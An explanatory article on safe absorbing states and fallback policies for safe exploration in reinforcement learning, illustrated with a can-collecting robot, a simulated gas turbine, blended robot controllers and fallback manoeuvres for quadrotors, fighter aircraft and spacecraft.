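# Safe absorbing states for exploration in reinforcement learning

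## What a safe absorbing state is and why exploration needs one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it learns to make the total reward large. Because nobody tells the agent which action is right, it must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. This is called exploration. A bad action may lose only a few points in a video game, but it can destroy a helicopter. A safe absorbing state is a situation where the agent can stay without harm for as long as it needs to and then leave again, such as hovering for a drone. The idea is for people who know the domain to specify this state, and the action that keeps the agent in it, before learning begins, so that the agent has somewhere to go when exploration becomes too risky.

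### A robot that collects cans

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, illustrates all the basic concepts with a small example. A robot collects empty cans in an office. Its *state* is the charge of its battery, which is either high or low. In either state, its possible *actions* include searching for cans and waiting for someone to bring it one; at low charge it can also go home and recharge. The *transition* probability T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Waiting leaves the charge unchanged and recharging raises it from low to high, both with probability 1. Searching at high charge may reduce it to low. Searching at low charge leaves it low with probability β and drains the battery with probability 1 − β, after which a person has to rescue the robot. The *reward* is 1 for each can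 and −3 for each rescue.

A *policy*, written π, is the agent's rule for picking actions, for instance "search when high, recharge when low". To compare policies, we need to reduce a whole future of rewards to a single number, usually the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a can collected ten steps from now counts about a third as much as one collected now. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, usually with the discount factor, make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

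Because of the rescuer, the robot can drain its battery a hundred times, losing three cans' worth of reward each time, and learn that searching at low charge is a poor idea. Without him, the drained battery would become a third state, empty, from which no action leads out. The robot could then discover the danger of searching at low charge only once, and could never act on what it had learned.

### Random and optimistic exploration

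The simplest exploration rule, ε-greedy, takes the action that looks best so far with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any action at random. At low charge the robot has three actions, so it searches with probability at least ε/3 on each step, however much it has learned. If ε = 0.1 and a search at low charge drains the battery one time in ten, each step at low charge carries at least a 1 in 300 risk of draining it. The chance that the battery has drained passes one half by the 208th such step and 96 per cent by the thousandth. In general, if one of k actions is fatal with probability q, the chance of surviving n visits to that state is at most (1 − εq/k)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. Lowering ε over time changes this only if ε falls so fast that its values over all those visits have a finite sum. Then the agent makes only finitely many random trials there, and it may stop exploring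 before it has learned the task.

An agent that explores randomly has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) give the example of a helicopter learning to hover, which can crash constantly under ε-greedy exploration.

Optimistic exploration is more purposeful, but it is worse for the can robot. In *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the agent keeps a complete model of its world, which initially assigns the highest possible reward to every action in every state. The agent follows the best policy for this model and corrects an entry once it has tried that action in that state often enough. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that such an agent is always either doing nearly as well as possible or learning something new, and that it reaches near-optimal reward in a number of steps polynomial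 in the size of the problem. But until the robot has searched at low charge often enough, its model assigns that action the highest possible reward, so the robot will run its battery down to reach low charge and then search repeatedly. With three states, a horizon of ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the proof requires about 1.7 billion trials of each action in each state. Even with a practical threshold of 100 trials, the robot's chance of surviving them is below 3 in 100,000. It avoids these trials only if the behaviour it already knows earns about the maximum reward, so that an untried action has nothing to add, or if the untried action is too hard to reach.

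Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge this limit. They describe a state in which one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value, and they note that a learner without prior knowledge cannot guess the right one. They say their results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other, a condition called ergodicity. The can robot meets this condition only when it has its rescuer.

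In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) ran several exploration methods in two simulated worlds, a grid with islands of safe cells among dangerous ones and a platform game in which some jumps lead to an unavoidable fall. R-max reached an average of 5,016 unsafe states in the grid and 542 in the game, while ε-greedy reached 915 and 768. A third method, which is optimistic like R-max but explores only where a path to the goal might lie, still reached 85 and 83. The methods that Roderick and colleagues confined to actions already established as safe reached none. The larger counts were possible only in simulation, because a physical robot would not have survived its first failure.

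Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that no exploration rule can avoid this problem if it has to succeed in every environment. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as is possible from their current position in any environment with computable probabilities. An agent that has ruined itself can meet this standard, since it no longer has any better option. For an asymptotically optimal agent, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or ends up with no recognisable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world nearly always has the means to destroy itself.

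The proof depends on a lemma that such an agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose it tried some course of action only finitely many times. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after one more try. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent must try again. If each try carries at least some fixed chance p of destruction, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which again goes to zero as n grows.

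The theorem assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward for ever. Much the same exception spares an R-max agent. The theorem also gives no time bound, so a particular robot may well finish its working life intact. Most importantly here, it applies only to agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance, so it does not cover an agent whose designers have excluded some environments because they know that a certain action is harmless.

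### Safe now and safe from now on

Forbidding only the actions that immediately cause a failure is not enough for safety, because an earlier action can make a failure unavoidable. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker. When the walker loses balance, nothing bad has happened yet and the reward is still zero, but no later action can prevent the fall.

The *constraint set* contains all states in which failure has not yet happened, including the one where the walker has lost balance. A *doomed state* is one in the constraint set from which no policy can rule out failure. Hans and colleagues call such a state supercritical in their 2008 study of a gas turbine. A *safe absorbing set* is a smaller set inside the constraint set. The agent never leaves it while taking the *fallback action*, a particular action supplied from knowledge of the domain. For the walker, the safe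 absorbing set is the platform at the end of the rope, and the fallback action is to stay there.

This depends on closedness, which Roderick and colleagues define for state-action pairs. A set Z of such pairs is closed if, for every pair (s, a) in Z and every state s′ with T(s, a, s′) > 0, there is some action a′ such that (s′, a′) is also in Z. In other words, whatever state a permitted action leads to, a permitted action is available there. Z is safe if it is closed and no pair in it is a failure.

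An agent that starts in a state of Z and takes only actions permitted by Z never leaves Z. The proof is by induction. The agent is in Z at time 0. If it is in a state s of Z at time t, it takes an action a with (s, a) in Z. Because Z is closed, every state it can reach at time t + 1 also has a permitted action, so the agent is still in Z.

The argument holds for any number of steps. This matters because a rule that is safe with probability 0.9999 on each step, independently of the others, stays safe for 10,000 steps only 37 per cent of the time. Roderick and colleagues reject such per-step guarantees because a dangerous action becomes certain over a long enough run.

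In the office without a rescuer, the pairs (high, search), (high, wait), (low, wait) and (low, recharge) form a closed set, and the only pair missing is (low, search). The robot may explore inside this set as randomly as it likes. The office has no doomed states, because the robot can always wait or recharge at low charge. One can find the largest safe closed set by starting with all pairs that are not failures, deleting every pair that might lead to a state with no permitted action left, and repeating the deletion until nothing changes. Roderick and colleagues use a similar pruning step in their algorithm. On the tightrope, the first round deletes every action of a walker who has lost balance, since all of them end in a fall. If every movement on the rope carries some chance of losing balance, however small, the next round deletes all those movements, and the round after that deletes the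 step out from the platform, leaving only the action of standing on the platform. Closedness in this strict sense does not depend on how unlikely a bad outcome is, so it can forbid nearly every action in a noisy environment.

### Two senses of "absorbing"

An absorbing state of a Markov process is one that the process never leaves. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto simplify their notation for tasks that end, such as games, by treating the end as an absorbing state that gives a reward of zero forever. An empty battery and a wrecked helicopter are also absorbing states. A robot that is permanently switched off is in a safe absorbing state, but it will not learn anything there.

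Exploration needs a state that is absorbing in a weaker sense, in which the agent can stay as long as it chooses and leave when it chooses. The can robot can do this by waiting. Its charge is certain to stay the same while it waits, and at any moment it can search or, at low charge, recharge instead. If waiting were its only action, high and low would each be absorbing in the strict sense.

If an agent could not leave a safe state, retreating there would end its learning. Roderick and colleagues address the same problem for whole regions, which they call safe islands, that an agent can enter safely but cannot safely leave. They exclude these islands because, although harmless, they might trap the agent forever with a poor policy. Under their definition, an action is safe only if the agent can afterwards return to its initial safe set with probability 1 and without failing on the way. They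 also require that the agent can get from any state in the initial set to any other without leaving the set. As a result, some harmless states stay off limits.

### What the agent must know before its first step

However careful an agent is, it cannot learn from experience which action is safe to take first. Suppose two worlds look the same at the start and offer the same two actions, A and B, but A is fatal in one world and B is fatal in the other. The agent cannot tell the worlds apart before it acts, so it picks A with the same probability p in both. It then dies with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, and one of these is at least 1/2. If there are k actions and only one is harmless, the probability of death is at least 1 − 1/k in at least one of the possible worlds. Roderick and colleagues accordingly state that without prior knowledge no guarantee can cover the first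 and subsequent steps of learning, and García and Fernández reach the same conclusion for high-risk environments in general.

The knowledge can take several forms. The most direct is an initial safe set, which lists states and actions that keep the agent among them. Roderick and colleagues start from such a set and extend it using a measure of how similar actions are. Another form is a model that gives the transition probabilities, or at least bounds on them, from which one can compute a closed set by the pruning described above. A third is a trusted controller that keeps the system safe, although nobody has written down the set of states in which it succeeds. García and Fernández note that a person or a simple controller can fill this role and need not be an expert at the task. This makes the approach practical, because a controller that can hover is usually far easier to build than one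 that flies well.

Demonstrations and good starting values help less. They steer the agent towards sensible behaviour early on, but García and Fernández point out that later exploration can still take it into states it has no information about, where it needs another mechanism to avoid catastrophe.

### Bounded exploration

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, contains an early statement of the idea in AI safety. It notes that ε-greedy and R-max do not try to avoid dangerous situations, and that strategies which explore coherently over long stretches could do more harm than random ones. One remedy it lists is bounded exploration, in which designers let the agent run freely within a part of the state space they know is safe, meaning that the agent can recover from even the worst action there or that the harm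 is limited. The paper's example is a quadcopter flying high enough that a human or another policy has ample time to rescue it if something goes wrong.

A quadcopter that starts high above the ground will descend out of that region if it flies badly for long enough, so the region is not a closed set. Height only gives the craft time to recover. If its motors cut out at 100 metres, it hits the ground after about four and a half seconds (ignoring air resistance), and the rescue has to begin well before that because the craft must also brake. The example therefore also depends on a reliable way to stop the fall and something safe to do afterwards, such as hovering. Amodei and colleagues come closer to this under another heading, trusted policy oversight, which uses a model of the environment to limit exploration to actions from which a trusted policy can recover. Under that rule, the quadcopter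 may dive as long as it can pull out in time.

Amodei and colleagues contrast such methods with the common practice of hard-coding the avoidance of particular disasters, for instance by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it is too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that it will work for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. A safe absorbing set requires less foresight, since the designers have to establish that one region and one action are safe instead of anticipating every failure outside that region. They must still know what counts as a failure and have a safe action available. For a power grid, it is not obvious what that action would be, since switching everything off is itself one of the failures to avoid.

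## Choosing the fallback action from knowledge of the domain

A power grid may have no obvious safe action, but many machines do. A designer can look for it by working backwards from the damage:

1. Name the failures.
2. For each failure, find the quantity whose growth leads to it, such as speed or temperature.
3. Find an action that stops or reverses that growth.
4. Mark the states in which the action does so in time.
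5. Check that the action is available in all those states, needs little sensing and does not depend on anything the agent is still learning.

For the can robot without a rescuer, the failure is an empty battery, and the growing quantity is the charge used since the last visit to the charger. Waiting stops the growth and recharging reverses it. Waiting needs no sensors, whereas recharging needs a clear path to the charger, so waiting is the sturdier fallback action. (A real robot also uses some charge while it waits, which limits how long it can do so.)

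The third and fourth steps have a simple mathematical form. Let g(s) be the growing quantity in state s, and let G be the level at which damage begins. Suppose that, within some region, the fallback action never raises g and never takes the agent out of the region. Then for any c below G, the states of the region with g(s) ≤ c form a safe absorbing set, by the same induction as for closed sets. Such a g is a weak form of Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove stability. If the machine can fail in several ways, the same action must keep all the corresponding quantities from rising. For example, cutting an aircraft's engine keeps the engine from overheating but doesn't stop the aircraft from losing altitude.

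Growth often continues for a while after the agent begins to act against it. The designer therefore also needs a *fallback policy*, which brings the agent back to the safe absorbing set from outside and keeps it there. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) set two requirements for such policies in their review of methods that rely on them, *Backup-Based Safety Filters*. The policy must keep the agent in the safe absorbing set once it is there, and must bring it in from every state in some neighbourhood of the set. Without the second requirement, an agent that strayed slightly outside might have no way back. The *recoverable set* consists of the states from which the policy can bring the agent into the safe absorbing set and keep it there, without a failure on the way.

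NASA's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) call for every spacecraft to have a fallback mode called Safe Hold, in which the spacecraft stays thermally safe and generates more power than it uses. The fault that triggers Safe Hold must not also make Safe Hold unsafe, and the mode should use as little hardware as possible, because complexity makes it less robust. In a learning agent, the fault may well lie in what the agent has learned. If a half-trained neural network misjudges a vehicle's speed, a fallback policy that reads the speed from the same network will fail too.

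The rules also call for end-to-end tests to confirm that a controller pushes in the right direction. NASA notes that failed thrusters and reversed polarities have set spacecraft spinning several times. A fallback action with the wrong sign would speed up the growth it is meant to stop.

### Where the action comes from

Recent methods for safe exploration often leave the choice of fallback to the user. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that someone provides a safe controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes a linear fallback policy and a set within which that policy keeps the system. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) says that the origin of the fallback controller does not matter to its analysis. A proof can reasonably ignore the origin because it needs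 only certain properties of the controller, but in practice the origin affects how far the agent can explore and what can go wrong.

One source is a physical equilibrium, a state in which the forces on the system balance. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use a simple linear controller that provably holds the system in a small region around an equilibrium. They note that such hand-designed controllers are easy to certify but typically work from only a small fraction of the states from which recovery is possible. They therefore use reinforcement learning to train a second policy that brings the system into the region from further away. This policy needs no proof of its own because, at each step, the method simulates it from the current state and checks that it reaches the region in time without a failure. In simulation, the method kept a vehicle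 in its lane and flew a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state, both without a safety violation. The guarantee assumes known, deterministic dynamics.

The second source is dissipation, in which the dangerous quantity decreases by itself once the agent stops adding to it. For example, friction brings a hanging pendulum to rest from any swing, whereas an equilibrium may need constant correction, as when a controller balances a pendulum upright. Dissipation requires the least sensing and skill, but it can be slow, and the quantity may keep growing until the agent has fully cut off its supply.

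*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) points out that a plant already running without reinforcement learning often has a basic controller, which can serve as the fallback policy if it acts safely. The designer can check the controller's operating record, but that record covers only states the controller itself has brought the plant into. An exploring agent may hand over control in other states, so the designer still has to work out which of those the controller can recover from.

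Many plants also have an engineered shutdown. The International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia describes protection systems that detect excessive speed or temperature and then cut power to a motor or open a relief valve. According to the equipment maker MTL Instruments (2002), such systems are independent of normal process control, so an error by the learning agent need not disable them. They can still fail, since the ILO Encyclopaedia gives them only a certain probability of being available on demand. Shutdowns also differ in how they stop a machine. Schneider Electric, another equipment maker, uses definitions from international standards in which Safe Torque Off removes power from the motor, an uncontrolled stop, whereas Safe Stop 1 first slows the motor within set limits. A heavy flywheel may turn for a long time after a Safe Torque Off.

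A shutdown is usually a poor safe state for exploration. If a person has to inspect and restart the plant each time, the agent cannot leave the safe state on its own, and every shutdown takes staff time and interrupts operation. A shutdown is more useful as a last resort, for when a milder fallback action, such as running at low load, is not enough.

### A gas turbine that hums

Hans and colleagues, all of them at Siemens, tested their method on a simulated gas turbine that runs at low load as its fallback. Operators want as much power from a turbine as possible, but at high power the combustion chamber begins to vibrate, or hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. The simulation has two state variables, the fuel level f, which runs from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the humming h. At each step the agent lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. With f′ for the new fuel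 level, the new humming h′ and the reward r are

h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

Each step multiplies the humming by twice the new fuel level, but the humming never falls below f′/5. The first term of the reward function rewards power, and the second penalizes humming above that minimum. Hans and colleagues count any transition with a reward below −1 as damage to the turbine and call it fatal.

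The humming is the dangerous quantity here, and the fuel level controls it. When the fuel is above 0.5, the multiplier in the equation for h′ is greater than 1 and the humming grows. The humming stays constant at 0.5 and shrinks below it. If the agent holds the fuel at 0.45, the humming decreases by a tenth each step and falls from 2 to its floor of 0.09 in thirty steps. The states with fuel at most 0.5 and humming at most 5 form a safe absorbing set under the action "keep". The humming never rises above 5 there, so its penalty never exceeds 1 and the reward never drops below −1.

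Outside this set, the agent can lower the fuel by only 0.05 per step, and the humming keeps growing until the fuel reaches 0.5. A turbine at fuel 0.9 with humming 2 earns a reward of about 3.1, more than three times what it earns at fuel 0.5 with humming at its floor. The table compares this turbine with one that starts at the same fuel but with humming 0.73. In both cases the agent cuts the fuel at every step.

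| Fuel after the step | Humming, starting from 2 | Reward | Humming, starting from 0.73 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.40 | 2.47 | 1.24 | 2.84 |
| 0.80 | 5.44 | 1.44 | 1.99 | 2.43 |
| 0.75 | 8.16 | −0.32 | 2.98 | 1.93 |
| 0.70 | 11.42 | −3.13 | 4.17 | 1.31 |
| 0.65 | 14.85 | −6.98 | 5.42 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 17.82 | −11.09 | 6.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.55 | 19.60 | −13.99 | 7.16 | −0.78 |
| 0.50 | 19.60 | −14.22 | 7.16 | −0.99 |
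| 0.45 | 17.64 | −11.51 | 6.44 | −0.80 |

The turbine that starts with humming 2 suffers damage on the fourth step, although the agent has only cut fuel. The other turbine narrowly avoids damage. The exact limit at fuel 0.9 is a humming of 0.7316. As fuel falls to 0.5, the humming grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.0, or about 9.8, and at fuel 0.5 the reward drops below −1 once the humming exceeds 7.17.

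No other policy could have saved the first turbine. Any policy that brings the fuel down to 0.5 must pass through every level in between, so it multiplies the humming by at least the same factor of 9.8. A policy that never brings the fuel down to 0.5 multiplies the humming by at least 1.1 at every step. The state at fuel 0.9 and humming 2 is therefore doomed. An agent could hardly detect this from the current reward, which is 3.11 in the doomed state and 3.23 in the one that can still recover.

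The limit is stricter in practice because a turbine that starts at low fuel cannot reach 0.9 with so little humming. If it starts at fuel 0.5 with humming at its floor of 0.1, and the agent raises the fuel at every step, it reaches 0.85 with humming at 0.98. The agent can still prevent damage at that point by cutting the fuel. Raising the fuel once more takes the turbine to 0.9 with humming at 1.76, which dooms it. Keeping the fuel at 0.85 for another step also dooms it, because the humming rises to 1.67, above the limit of 1.24 for that fuel level. Hans and colleagues call a state like this one *critical* because the agent can still get back, but at least one available action leads to damage or to a doomed state. They define a safe state as one that is neither critical nor doomed.

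The simulation is weak at the first step of the design procedure because it defines damage by the reward, which lets extra power offset extra humming. The turbine tolerates humming of about 10.5 at fuel 0.9 but only 5 at fuel 0, which is hard to reconcile with a physical limit on vibration. A designer would do better to define the damage limit separately from the reward, so that high output cannot offset damage.

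### Two fallback policies compared

Hans and colleagues gave the agent one of two fallback policies. The prespecified one stands in for an existing plant controller that is safe but not optimal. It raises the fuel level f when f is 0.4 or less and lowers it otherwise. It does not use the humming reading, so a failed humming sensor would not affect it. When it starts with fuel above 0.5, it cuts fuel at every step until fuel is below that level, so by the argument above it recovers from as many of those states as any policy can. It then settles into alternating between fuel 0.40 and 0.45, with the humming at its minimum. Its average reward there is 0.725 per step, compared with 1.166 for the best possible policy, so the agent has a reason to leave.

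The other fallback policy came from data, for cases where no trusted controller exists. An ordinary reinforcement learning method is unsuitable for this purpose because it maximises a sum of rewards, and a policy can gain a large sum while accepting an occasional fatal transition. Hans and colleagues replaced the sum by a minimum:

Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ r(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

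Q(s, a) is the worst reward still to come after action a in state s, if the next state is always the worst possible one and the agent always takes the best next action. The fallback policy takes the action with the highest Q. Siemens' patent *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*, which covers the same experiments in more detail, warns that the computation should start from plus infinity, because a Q of minus infinity everywhere also satisfies the equation.

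Siemens trained the learned fallback policy on 324 transitions recorded while a teacher controlled the turbine. It set Q to minus infinity for every action that the teacher had not tried in a recorded state, so that the policy would never choose it. In a state missing from the record, the policy chose the same action as in the nearest recorded state. In many states the teacher had tried only one action, and not the best one, so the policy had to choose that action and reduced the humming more slowly than the prespecified policy did.

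Before trying a new action, the agent estimated the lowest reward it would receive if it took that action and then followed the fallback policy. Hans and colleagues call this estimate the safety function. The agent calculated it by fitting a quadratic curve to the outcomes of similar earlier trials, by default the ten nearest. If the estimate was below −1, the agent did not take the action. The estimate depends on the fallback policy, so a slower policy makes more actions look dangerous. Kim and colleagues find the same source of excessive caution in methods that judge an action by whether the fallback policy could still rescue the system afterwards.

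The agent starts with no earlier trials to learn from, so it first follows the fallback policy until it settles and assigns level 0 to every state it has visited. It then tries every action judged safe in those states. A new state reached this way gets a level one higher than the state before it, and the fallback policy then brings the agent back to known states. Any other new states on the way back get the same level as their predecessor, because following the fallback policy does not make the agent's situation worse. The agent moves to the next level only when it has tried or rejected every action at the current one. It therefore explores outwards from the safe absorbing set and always has nearby experience on which to base its next estimate.

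To try the remaining actions at a level, the agent must be able to return to particular states. In the experiment with the prespecified fallback policy, it kept a graph of the states it had seen and searched the graph for a path to the one it needed. This works only if an action always has the same result and there are few enough states, so Hans and colleagues had the simulation round the humming to the nearest 0.02. In the experiment with the learned fallback policy, they left the simulation unchanged, grouped similar states into clusters and trained a separate policy to reach a chosen cluster.

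Neither experiment produced a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the state space. The learned fallback policy led to a smaller explored area because the safety function rejected actions unnecessarily early. Hans and colleagues then used the collected data to train policies for running the turbine with two methods. The first, dynamic programming, computed values for the recorded states and used the value of the nearest recorded state elsewhere. The second, neural fitted Q-iteration, trained a neural network on the recorded transitions.

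| | Prespecified fallback policy, graph search | Learned fallback policy, learned path planning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of exploration | about 52,000 | about 98,000 |
| Average reward, dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Average reward, neural fitted Q-iteration | 1.166 | 1.166 |
| Average reward of the optimal policy | 1.166 | 1.166 |

Exploring a smaller area reduced the reward by at most 3 per cent. Siemens explains that this area still included the states through which the optimal policy passes. The difference in exploration time is larger, and Siemens attributes it only partly to the fallback policy. The clusters also contributed, because the same action could have different results in two states of one cluster, which made paths less reliable. The two experiments differ in the fallback policy, the path planning and the rounding of the humming, so the effect of each cannot be separated.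 Even so, the results show that a rule as crude as "keep the fuel near 0.4" can support exploration that leads to an optimal policy.

The evidence comes from a deterministic simulation with two state variables, both of which the agent observes exactly. Hans and colleagues list high-dimensional problems and errors in the safety function among the open questions, and they had not yet tried the method on a real plant. Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues later proposed an approach that does not use a global safety function (*Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, 2018).

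### Making the whole action set safe

A designer who knows that humming cannot grow at fuel 0.5 or below can more simply forbid higher fuel levels. Every sequence of the remaining actions is then safe from any starting humming up to 5, so the agent can explore at random without a fallback policy or a safety function. But the best it can do is hold the fuel at 0.5 for a reward of 1 per step, 14 per cent less than the optimum. To get more, it has to raise the fuel above 0.5 for a while and then keep it below 0.5 until the humming has died down.

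Singh, Barto and colleagues (1993), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, used knowledge of the domain to train a simulated mobile robot to reach a goal as fast as possible without touching the walls. One environment had two rooms joined by a corridor, and another was shaped like a horseshoe. They used a known map to build two controllers that each lead to the goal safely, and let the agent choose only how to blend them instead of choosing accelerations directly.

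Both controllers come from Laplace's equation, ∇²φ = 0, whose solutions have no local minima inside the free space. If φ is lowest at the goal, a robot that always moves downhill on φ cannot get stuck in a hollow on the way. The behaviour near walls depends on the conditions that the solution must meet there. With Dirichlet conditions, which fix the value of φ at the walls, the robot moves away from a wall at right angles. With Neumann conditions, which fix the slope of φ across the wall, it moves parallel to it. In state s the blended action is

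(1 − k(s)) π_D(s) + k(s) π_N(s), with k(s) between 0 and 1,

where π_D is the Dirichlet controller, π_N is the Neumann controller and the agent learns k.

A blend of two safe policies can be unsafe. If one policy passes a pillar on the left and the other passes it on the right, their average may run into it. Here the blend works because, at a wall, one controller points directly away from the wall and the other runs along it, so no mixture of them points into it. The robot could still stop short of the goal if the two controllers pointed in exactly opposite directions and k made them cancel. Singh and colleagues note that this case is extremely unlikely and that the program can check for it.

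In both environments the learned blend reached the goal faster than either controller alone. The gain was larger in the two-room environment, where the agent learned to follow the Neumann controller in the left-hand room and the Dirichlet controller in the right-hand one. Singh and colleagues also trained an agent on the raw accelerations in that environment. This agent needed more than 20,000 trials to match the blending agent's performance after 100, and it crashed into the walls more than 200 times. Its final solution was 6 per cent better, because blending the two controllers cannot produce some fast paths.

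The safety argument holds for a robot that can change its velocity instantly. The simulated robot had limited acceleration, so it could be moving too fast to turn away from a wall, and Singh and colleagues claim only a reduced risk in that case. They do not report the blending agent's crash count, so it cannot be compared with the 200.

Restricting the actions takes less work when one construction covers the whole task. Singh and colleagues needed a complete map with fixed obstacles, but solving two equations on it gave them a safe range of actions at every point. With only one number to choose, the agent learned much faster. If the obstacles move or the map is incomplete, the designer has to repeat the work or give up the guarantee. A fallback action requires knowledge of a much smaller part of the state space and leaves the agent free to use the rest. In the turbine example, this freedom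 yields about 17 per cent more reward than capping the fuel at 0.5. However, the agent must check at every step that it can still get back, which requires either a model of the system or a safety function learned from data. For a robot with limited acceleration, it may be worth using both methods, with blended controllers for ordinary steering and hard braking as the fallback action when the robot approaches a wall too fast.

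## Environments that have such an action, and some that do not

Braking works for a robot on a floor because the floor supports it after it stops. An aircraft that stops in mid-air falls, and a spacecraft that switches off its thrusters keeps moving. Each machine therefore needs its own fallback action, and its physics determines how it reaches the safe absorbing set and what eventually forces it to leave. Most of the tests below put a human pilot or a conventional controller in charge, or kept the learning agent in simulation, so they are better evidence that fallback actions work than that an agent can use them to explore safely.

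### A quadrotor that hovers

A quadrotor hovers when it is stationary and its rotors' thrust equals its weight. Nothing passively damps its motion, so a controller has to correct its tilt and thrust many times a second. The designer needs to know the craft's mass, inertia and motor limits.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe outdoor flights in which a quadrotor had to stay inside a box-shaped geofence, a boundary that exists only in software. Far from the walls, their fallback policy stops the craft. Within a set margin of a wall, it first backs the craft away, more slowly as the gap widens. The safe absorbing set is every state inside the box with speed close to zero. With a human pilot giving the commands, the system stopped the quadrotor from more than 100 km/h before it crossed a vertical geofence. Braking from 100 km/h at a constant 1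 g takes 39 metres and nearly three seconds, so at that speed the recoverable set ends at least 39 metres from the wall.

A small quadrotor can hover for perhaps half an hour before its battery runs out, so a complete fallback policy also needs a place to land.

Yun and colleagues tested learning agents on a simulated quadrotor, with a fallback policy that returns the craft to a small region around an equilibrium. The agents had to follow a vertical loop whose top lay half a metre above a ceiling that the craft must not cross. From the states that matter for this task, a hand-designed recovery policy succeeded 60 per cent of the time and a trained one 84 per cent. Near the ceiling, the figures were 35.5 and 69.3 per cent. The agent with the trained recovery policy strayed 0.59 metres from the loop on a typical measure of error, compared with 1.34 metres for the agent with the hand-designed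 policy, and neither crossed the ceiling in 10,000 test flights. Both agents had the same kind of resting state, and the difference in performance came from how much of the surrounding space each could return from.

### An aircraft that turns or circles

A fixed-wing aircraft needs airspeed to stay up, so its fallback action must keep it moving. In a level turn at bank angle φ and speed V, the wings must produce lift equal to 1/cos φ times the aircraft's weight, and the turn's radius is V²/(g tan φ). At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the pilot feels 2 g, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, and a half-circle takes 37 seconds.

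Singletary and colleagues used a level half-turn as the fallback for the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The turn takes the aircraft away from a geofence, and staying level keeps it from crossing a floor or ceiling. The system mixes the pilot's command with the turn and gives the turn more weight as the margin of safety shrinks. At the boundary of the recoverable set, only the turn acts, which avoids the problem that the average of two safe policies can be unsafe.

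In September 2024, a pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, he started just below 21,000 feet, tried to climb through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then tried to descend through a floor at 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another test, he pulled hard against a limit of 4 g, and the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a short delay. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes. They model the aircraft as a point mass and ignore wind.

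After the half-turn, the aircraft flies straight away from the fence. With only one fence, this is safe until the fuel runs low, but in a closed airspace the aircraft will eventually meet the opposite side unless it circles. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) proves that, in a model of a fixed-wing aircraft, a circling controller keeps the aircraft in a set of steady turns that all stay inside the permitted airspace. In simulation, another controller tried to push the aircraft through the fence but failed.

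A circle also makes safety easy to check. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) points out that an aircraft on a periodic path passes through the same positions on every lap. If one lap is free of collisions with the terrain, so are all the others, so checking one lap is enough. This holds only if the obstacles don't move and the aircraft can hold its circle in the wind, and fuel still limits how long it can stay there.

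At 15 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, a small drone turns in a circle about 80 metres across, which may not fit in a narrow valley. *Autonomous Active Mapping in Steep Alpine Environments with Fixed-wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) maps where a drone can circle in the Alps while keeping the distances from the ground that regulations require. Elsewhere, the drone may fly through but cannot wait. These areas can still belong to the recoverable set if, before the drone enters, there is a known clear path to a place further on where it can circle.

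### A spacecraft that coasts

A spacecraft that approaches another one can use an orbit as its resting state. Let x be its height above the target and y its distance ahead of the target, and let n be the angular speed of the target's circular orbit. When the thrusters are off, the standard linear equations for relative motion give a path in which every term repeats once per orbit except one. That term, in y, is

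−3(ẏ₀ + 2nx₀)t

where x₀ and ẏ₀ are the starting height and the starting speed along the orbit. If ẏ₀ = −2nx₀, the term vanishes and the spacecraft goes round an ellipse forever. If also ẋ₀ = ny₀/2, the target lies at the centre of the ellipse, and the spacecraft never comes closer to it than half the ellipse's shorter axis.

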